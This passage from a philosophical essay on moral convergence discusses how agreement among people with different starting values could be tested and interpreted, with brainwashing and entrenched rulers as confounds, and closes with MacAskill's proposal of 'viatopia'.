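These arguments are strongest against the kind of agreement that interests Forethought, which has to be precise enough for people to want almost the same ideal future, down to which experiences are best. Agreement on a land law can be much less precise. The comparison with random walkers also assumes that nothing draws them together, and someone who expects convergence would deny that. But they would have to say what draws people together, and neither past progress nor present agreement gives clear evidence that anything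 does.

If the baselines did converge, what this showed would depend on what else we had varied.

| Result | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Different baselines, one procedure, same conclusion | The choice among these baselines makes no difference | Whether the procedure overrode what people cared about |
| Different baselines, several procedures, same conclusion | No single designer's choices decided the result | Whether the designers and baselines share a bias |
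| Each baseline keeps its own conclusion under every procedure | People's starting values decide the result | Whose values to act on |
| The conclusion changes with the procedure | The designers' choices decide the result | Which procedure to use |

Convergence under one procedure could be a bad sign, because brainwashing would also produce it. In the version of the toy model in which both arguments work on everybody, ten arguments bring people from opposite extremes to almost the same weight. To rule out brainwashing, we could ask whether Ana and Sina, as they are now, would recognise the conclusion as an answer to problems they already had. This is close to MacIntyre's test for a rival tradition, and Yudkowsky's measure of distance would also be relevant.

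Agreement is also better evidence when the starting points are independent. Human baselines are not fully independent, because they share a biology and a history of trade and empire, and one AI might supply the arguments for all of them. If only humans converged, that might reflect only the common human standard that Yudkowsky expects, and no truth beyond it. Forethought suggests asking whether aliens and AIs would reach the same views. Even if they did, all of them and humans might share a mistake. Humans could also have good reason to act on what humans agree about even if aliens and AIs disagreed.

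The test can also become worthless over time. Forethought expects that people may eventually be able to make their own beliefs permanent, and gives the example of a zealot who makes himself permanently certain of his religion. Rulers might also design later generations to approve of them. Researchers who then extrapolated from thousands of different people would find excellent agreement, but the rulers would have produced all of it. This could happen gradually. A government that secures its power for 10 years might use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those 20 years to secure the next 40.

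MacAskill proposes aiming instead for what he calls viatopia, a state of the world from which society can guide itself towards very good outcomes without knowing in advance what they are. He suggests that the risk of catastrophe there would be very low, many moral views could flourish, many futures would remain open, and people would make major decisions reflectively. This would at least preserve the different baselines. It isn't neutral either, since it suits people who are happy for their children to choose among many ways of life. The elders of Sina's village might object that if their children grow up with that choice, most will leave, and the families will have nobody to work the land.
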